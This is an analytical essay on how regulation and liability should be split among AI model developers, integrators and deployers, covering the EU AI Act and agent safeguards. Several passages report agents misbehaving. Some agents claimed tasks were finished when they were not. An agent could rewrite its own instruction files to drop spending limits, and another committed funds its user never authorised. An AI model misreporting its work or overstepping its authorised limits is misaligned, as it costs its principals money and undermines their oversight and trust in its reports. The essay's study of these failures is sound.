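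The simulations may exaggerate the problem because they used only 50 or 100 queries to estimate each explanation, whereas Hopkins and colleagues say companies typically need hundreds or thousands. A downstream firm could send that many queries through its suppliers' models and explain the whole system directly, but its API bill could rise by several orders of magnitude. One useful duty for developers would therefore be to give integrators cheap access for testing, because documentation is a poor substitute.

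Their other experiment is relevant to Brown's proposal to test the foundation model for bias. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to distinguish land birds from water birds, using each photograph's background as a stand-in for a sensitive characteristic such as race. Some of the original models were trained with a fairness requirement. The team then fine-tuned the models with fairness requirements that sometimes differed from the original ones.

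A downstream developer could undo the fairness of the original model, so a good test result upstream does not guarantee a fair product. But the stronger the original fairness requirement, the worse the combinations of accuracy and fairness that the fine-tuned models could achieve, and the original requirement mattered more than the one added later. These results come from bird photographs rather than job applications, and from classifiers far smaller than a modern foundation model, but they support giving bias duties to both companies in the recruitment chain. The software firm must test its own version, and the developer should disclose which fairness requirements it used, because these limit what the software firm can achieve.

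### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Regulating only the company that sells the finished product can backfire, even when both companies can improve safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using a game-theoretic model with a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it (an integrator, in the terms used here).

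The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the developer builds the model to a safety level *b*₀, at a cost of *c*₀*b*₀². Finally, the integrator raises safety to *b*₁, at a cost of *c*₁(*b*₁ − *b*₀)². The product earns *rb*₁, so customers pay more for a safer product. Either company can withdraw, and then both get nothing.

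The effect is easiest to see if *c*₀, *c*₁ and *r* all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Solving the model for that case gives these results:

| Rule | Safety after the developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the integrator only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the integrator | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

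With no rule, the developer invests in safety because a safer product earns more. Once the law requires the integrator to reach a safety level of 0.49, the developer can invest nothing and leave all the work to the integrator. The product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule, and the integrator loses nearly all its profit. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, by as much as a quarter. A minimum of 0.5 or more cannot reduce safety, so "weak" here means below the level the companies would have reached anyway.

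Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind exists whenever both companies get part of the revenue. They also prove that suitable minimums for both companies can leave both better off. Each company would gain if both invested more, but the integrator moves last and would be tempted to break a promise to do so. A legal minimum makes the promise believable. They suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

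The model treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply, so the integrator can always make up for what the developer neglects. In the recruitment case the integrator often could not, and then the likely result is a biased product or no product. The model also assumes that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly and that customers pay for safety. The assumption about customers is doubtful when they are employers and the people harmed are job applicants. The proofs cover the version in which safety is the only variable, but Laufer and colleagues found both effects again when they added performance and solved 49,686 games numerically. The model is a good reason not to regulate integrators alone, though it does not predict how much a real law would backfire.

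### How far the EU AI Act answers the problem

Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft EU AI Act in 2023 because it could burden downstream firms with duties that only a model's producer could meet. In a 2022 letter that Brown quotes, civil-society groups similarly argued that moving all the obligations downstream "would make these systems less safe", because downstream companies lack the skills and access to change the model. The groups accepted that those companies are best placed to arrange human oversight, keep logs and run extra tests for their particular use.

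The final Act became law in 2024 and divides duties among providers of general-purpose AI models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Most of its demanding rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment. In Brown's recruitment chain, the software firm would be the provider of a high-risk system, so it would have to manage risks throughout the system's life and make sure the system is accurate and robust.

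The developer of the foundation model has duties too, which partly answers the criticism. It must give information to the companies that build on its model. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

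Bias in hiring is not on that list. A developer might have to consider it under the code's more general process for identifying risks, but only if it met the criteria for systemic risk. The Act does not clearly impose Brown's proposed duty to test the foundation model for bias. For this harm, the arrangement is uncomfortably close to regulating only the integrator.

Article 25 deals with companies that change what a system is for. If an employer sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, the employer has turned it into a high-risk system and becomes its provider, with all the duties that follow. The employer may be badly equipped to meet those duties. The EU amended the article in 2026 through a package of changes known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the original provider must now help by supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance,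 disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing.

This addresses the criticism, but it has a large exception. The original provider owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use. That is reasonable when a provider is warning employers to choose another product, but less so if every major provider adds the same sentence to its terms while expecting customers to ignore it. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are stricter on the related question of when a general-purpose system counts as high-risk. Under them, a disclaimer does not keep a system out of that category if the provider's other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Applying the same approach to Article 25 would make the exception much narrower.

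The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the uses affected. The rules for these stand-alone uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed the rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

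The duties of general-purpose model providers began to apply in August 2025, so for now the Act imposes more duties on the foundation model's developer than on the firm that sells the recruitment service. This is roughly the reverse of what critics of the draft feared. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply to the firm and its customers.

The Omnibus also makes it easier to look for bias. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amended Act extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. An employer could use such data to check whether the service treats ethnic groups differently, and a developer could use it to test the foundation model. But a company that would rather not know whether its system is biased can decline to use the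 permission.

Supervision also remains divided. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, and its AI Office generally supervises systems built on them when the same corporate group makes both. If an independent software firm builds the recruitment service, a national authority normally supervises that service. Two regulators might therefore need to share information to investigate a biased recommendation, much as the companies must.

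## Who should be responsible for the safeguards on AI agents

The 2023 works by Cobbe and colleagues, Widder and Nafus, and Brown concern models, services and finished products. None of them is about AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out steps themselves, often through other software. Later authors disagree about who should be responsible for agents. The earlier ideas still help, but applying them to agents goes beyond the original claims.

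### What agents add

Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email can read the draft before sending it, whereas an agent may send the email itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* lists three features that agents add to language models: they work out how to reach a goal the user sets, they can use other AI systems and tools, and they can act directly, for instance by making a payment.

Suppose a hotel uses an agent to buy its supplies. One company developed the model, and another, the integrator, built the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and instructions. The agent uses outside tools, including a price-comparison service and the sellers' ordering systems. The scaffold requires a manager to approve any payment above £5,000.

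The agent finds the cheapest seller of bed linen. The seller's ordering system splits large orders between warehouses and charges for each part separately, so a £40,000 order goes through as ten payments of £4,000 and no manager sees it.

Every part of this system did what its maker intended. The model found cheap linen, the seller's system divided the order sensibly, and the approval rule checked each payment. Testing each part separately would not have revealed the problem. The integrator could hardly have tested the combination, because nobody had chosen the seller until the agent did. Cobbe and colleagues had already noted that the members of a supply chain can change from one event to the next. With an agent, software chooses the members, so the hotel may be paying companies beyond its accountability horizon.

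Some of those companies may be poor choices. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons that give agents new skills. More than 90% of the popular add-ons failed a security review.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A developer's own trial may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will perform at a customer's office, so the customer needs to run a trial too.

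### Dividing the safeguards on the hotel's agent

Brown's tests identify who has the information, incentive and practical ability to deal with a risk. The table applies them to the invented case of the hotel's agent, so the results are not findings by Brown or anyone else.

| Safeguard | Who knows enough to design it | Who controls it | Who has a reason to provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Developer | Developer | Developer, for harms that would damage its reputation |
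| Limits on permissions | Hotel | Integrator builds them, hotel sets them | Hotel |
| Human confirmation | Hotel | Integrator builds it, hotel staffs it | Hotel, though each check costs time |
| Logs | Integrator | Integrator | Hotel, unless the logs might count against it |
| Ability to stop the agent | Hotel and integrator | Hotel, integrator and developer | Hotel |
| Incident reports | Hotel knows the harm, the others may know the cause | Each company, for its own part | Hardly anyone |

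A developer can train its model to refuse certain requests, such as help with fraud. Every product built on the model then starts with that refusal, so training suits harms that nearly every customer would want to prevent. Training is no use for enforcing the hotel's budget, because a £40,000 linen order would be normal for a larger hotel. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of control, in which the model's provider shapes an agent through training and system-level constraints, and the agent's owner shapes it through instructions, tool permissions and settings.

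The hotel knows what it can afford, so it should set the spending limits, but the integrator has to supply limits that work. In OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold that Shapira and colleagues used, an agent can rewrite the files containing its own instructions, so it could ignore or remove a spending limit written there. A firmer limit would be enforced by code the agent cannot change, or by the payment service, and would cap the day's total as well as each payment. That cap would have stopped the linen order even if nobody knew about the seller's warehouses.

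Human confirmation matters most before an agent commits money. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Requiring his approval before the agent accepted would probably have prevented this. The integrator should build that approval step into the scaffold, but the hotel must give a manager enough time to consider each request, since people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

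The integrator is also best placed to keep the log, because its scaffold handles every step between the developer's model and the seller. The developer may see the text that reaches its model, and the seller sees only an order. The log should record what the agent did rather than rely on the agent's own summary, since Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Their twenty researchers were trying to make the agents fail, so these cases do not show how often this happens in normal use.

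A company may prefer not to keep such a log. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that thorough monitoring creates evidence against the company, while minimal monitoring lets it plead ignorance. A legal duty to keep logs would remove some of the advantage of monitoring less.

The hotel's staff are likely to notice a bad purchase first, so they need a way to stop the agent at once. The integrator should make sure that stopping the agent also cancels any unsent orders. The developer can cut off access to the model, which is useful if the same fault appears at many customers but crude for a problem with one hotel's linen orders.

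The EU AI Act would probably require few of these safeguards from the hotel or the integrator. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and buying linen is not among the uses it lists as high-risk. The developer of a powerful model has more to do, because the code of practice for such models requires extensive measures against misuse. The hotel would largely depend on its contract with the integrator for spending limits, approvals and logs.

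### Does accepting an output make a company responsible for it?

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a much simpler rule that he calls the Downstream Principle, under which whoever accepts an output from upstream is responsible for accepting it. The rule comes from Promise Theory, an account of how independent actors cooperate, in which each can make promises only for itself.

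Burgess assigns responsibility for each step of an agent's work. The model's provider is responsible for accepting a prompt and responding to it. The scaffold does not have to carry out the action the model suggests, so the integrator is responsible if it does, however inappropriate the suggestion was. An outside tool that receives a request is responsible for allowing access. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user has final responsibility for choosing to use the whole chain. However, providers remain responsible for serious bugs, and evidence of negligence can shift the blame.

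The rule gives each company a reason to check what it receives, and it leaves an integrator no excuse for building a scaffold that carries out every action the model outputs. That seems right, since the scaffold is the last place where software can block a bad action before it affects anyone.

However, a party may be able to refuse something without being able to judge it. The hotel could have declined to use the agent, but it had no way of knowing that the approval rule had a gap. Burgess shows at most that the hotel had a choice. Further argument is needed to show that it should bear the cost of choosing badly when somebody else had the relevant information. This rule for assigning responsibility also doesn't single out anyone in the linen case, because the scaffold accepted the model's suggestion, the seller accepted the order, the payment service accepted ten requests, and the hotel accepted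 the entire arrangement.

### Keeping the customer primarily responsible

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* also leaves the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI, at least where it is a regulated business such as a bank. (The paper calls this organisation the "user" and integrators "deployers".) A bank cannot control every action of its agent, but it governs the service in which the agent acts on its behalf. The regulator also needs somebody to hold to account. Developers and integrators would share responsibility for the risks they help to create.

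This is more practical than dividing responsibility equally, because a customer with a complaint would know where to start. But according to the paper, current rules make users liable for risks they cannot understand or control. Its solution depends on suppliers cooperating, and finance offers a precedent. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource services to ensure their suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering contracts designed for financial firms. The Treasury can go further with the largest suppliers by designating them "critical third parties", which brings them under direct supervision.

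The hotel has no financial regulator to support it, and its integrator could refuse. Even banks may have trouble, because suppliers will be reluctant to make promises about agents whose actions they cannot predict. Microsoft funded the research, which is relevant because the proposal leaves customers primarily responsible. But the proposal would also bring large AI suppliers under more regulation, so it does not obviously serve Microsoft's interests.

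Gardhouse and colleagues are more doubtful about relying on disclosure. They argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between developers, integrators and deployers, and that disclosure duties do not adequately deal with responsibility spread over so many organisations. The linen order supports their argument, because no supplier knew about the problem, so none could have disclosed it. This favours safeguards that work even when nobody has foreseen the particular failure, such as the cap on daily spending.

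### Could records settle who did what?

Hu and colleagues think nobody can assign responsibility for an agent's actions without detailed records of what each part contributed. They call these records provenance, and they want companies to produce them while the agent is running, so that somebody can intervene before harm is done.

They define a party's causal contribution as the difference that its decisions made to the probability of harm. For a party *p*, a harm *ω* and a sequence of steps *τ*, the contribution is

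*κ*(*p*, *ω*, *τ*) = Pr[*ω* | *τ*] − Pr[*ω* | *τ*₋ₚ],

where *τ*₋ₚ is the same sequence with *p*'s relevant decisions removed or neutralised. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to *κ*, but only if a reasonably informed actor in its position could have foreseen the harm. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap and failed to do so. All the shares add up to 1.

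Suppose, using invented numbers, that the unapproved linen order had a probability of 0.9, which would have fallen to 0.1 if either the integrator's rule had checked the day's total or the seller had not split the order. Each company then contributed 0.8. The seller did not know about the approval rule and could not have foreseen the harm, so the formula sensibly gives it a share of zero in this case. The integrator should have foreseen the harm, because splitting payments to stay below an approval limit is an old trick in procurement fraud.

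The definition works less well when two failures would each have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the hotel had also switched off approvals to save time. Fixing only the gap in the integrator's rule, or only switching approvals back on, would not have prevented the harm, so both contributions are zero even though both companies were careless. Courts have long faced this problem in ordinary accidents, and better records do not remove it. The definition also sets only the ratio between the companies' shares, so somebody still has to decide how much of the total to leave with institutions.

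Hu and colleagues tested whether software could give early warning of failure from records of agents at work. On four sets of test tasks, their trained monitors identified failing runs much better than chance. In one set, which involved using websites, a badly chosen search about a quarter of the way through a run indicated a 51% risk of failure. Such warnings are useful for deciding when to interrupt an agent, but they don't show who caused the failure. Hu and colleagues attribute the bad search to the developer of the agent's search skill, for not specifying what it should retrieve. That attribution required a judgement about who should have done what, which the monitor did not provide.

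They also consider the objection that record-keeping costs money and favours large companies. They reply that lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than lack of capability does, so good records would help adoption. That may be true of the industry, but a small integrator would still have to pay for the records before it gained any customers. A modest version of the proposal seems easier to defend. The integrator would keep a log of every action, approval and tool, and the hotel and any investigator could read it. The log would at least show that ten payments belonged to one order, though it would not calculate anyone's share.

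### How often do companies report their own incidents?

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says that monitoring duties usually fall on the organisations that develop, provide or deploy an AI system, and that each monitors with the data it can see. It argues that users, outside auditors, researchers and central incident databases must add what those organisations miss. In the hotel's case, a central body might notice that the same thing had happened to twenty other customers.

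*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what companies disclose voluntarily or under general business law. It collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and compared them with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must describe risks that matter to investors. The full comparison was possible for 1,901 incidents. The companies involved reported only 33 of these themselves, or 1.7%.

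Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before each incident. Companies had done so in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, 38% where they both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. Deployers seem less likely to warn of AI risks, perhaps because they cover those risks with general language about faulty products. But Tesla probably raises the figure for providers, because it had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents and the study does not count private drivers as deployers.

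These figures cover all kinds of AI since 2016, not only agents, and securities filings are only one place where companies disclose incidents. A large company need not tell investors about a small incident, and may have reported it to a regulator in confidence. Even so, the pattern suggests that incentives affect what companies disclose. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which tend to harm the company as well, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. A developer or integrator that loses nothing when the hotel overspends may not report it unless the law requires it to.

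The study is less informative about upstream companies. When Allmendinger and colleagues added suppliers of components, such as the general-purpose model inside another company's product, they found only 53 more incidents. The true number may be higher, because news stories may not mention whose model a product uses, and the sample includes only companies that file with the SEC. This excludes OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. It would be much easier to tell how often upstream models contribute to harm if incident reports always named the model, the scaffold and the tools.

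### Liability when an agent causes harm

Under California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law applies to every company in the hotel's chain but, as Yao notes, does not determine how to divide responsibility between them. Yao wants courts to use the log to find the point where the agent departed from what its user had authorised. In the Davos case, that point would be the sponsorship, since Heyneman had authorised the agent to seek meetings but not to spend $31,000.

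*Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers using that software. An integrator may therefore have to answer directly to the people its product affects, even when another organisation made the final decision to use it.

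The EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release. The directive could help a hotel guest injured by a faulty product, but it would not help the hotel recover the cost of its linen, because it compensates people rather than businesses. Hu and colleagues also discuss the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

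The most prominent American case involves a company that both built and ran its agents. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including one in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The case is pending. OpenAI could not blame an integrator or a customer for how it ran its own tests, so the main dispute will probably be over whether its precautions were good enough. A ruling could clarify how carefully a developer must test and monitor its own agents, but it would probably not settle how a hotel, an integrator and a developer should divide the cost of a £40,000 linen order.
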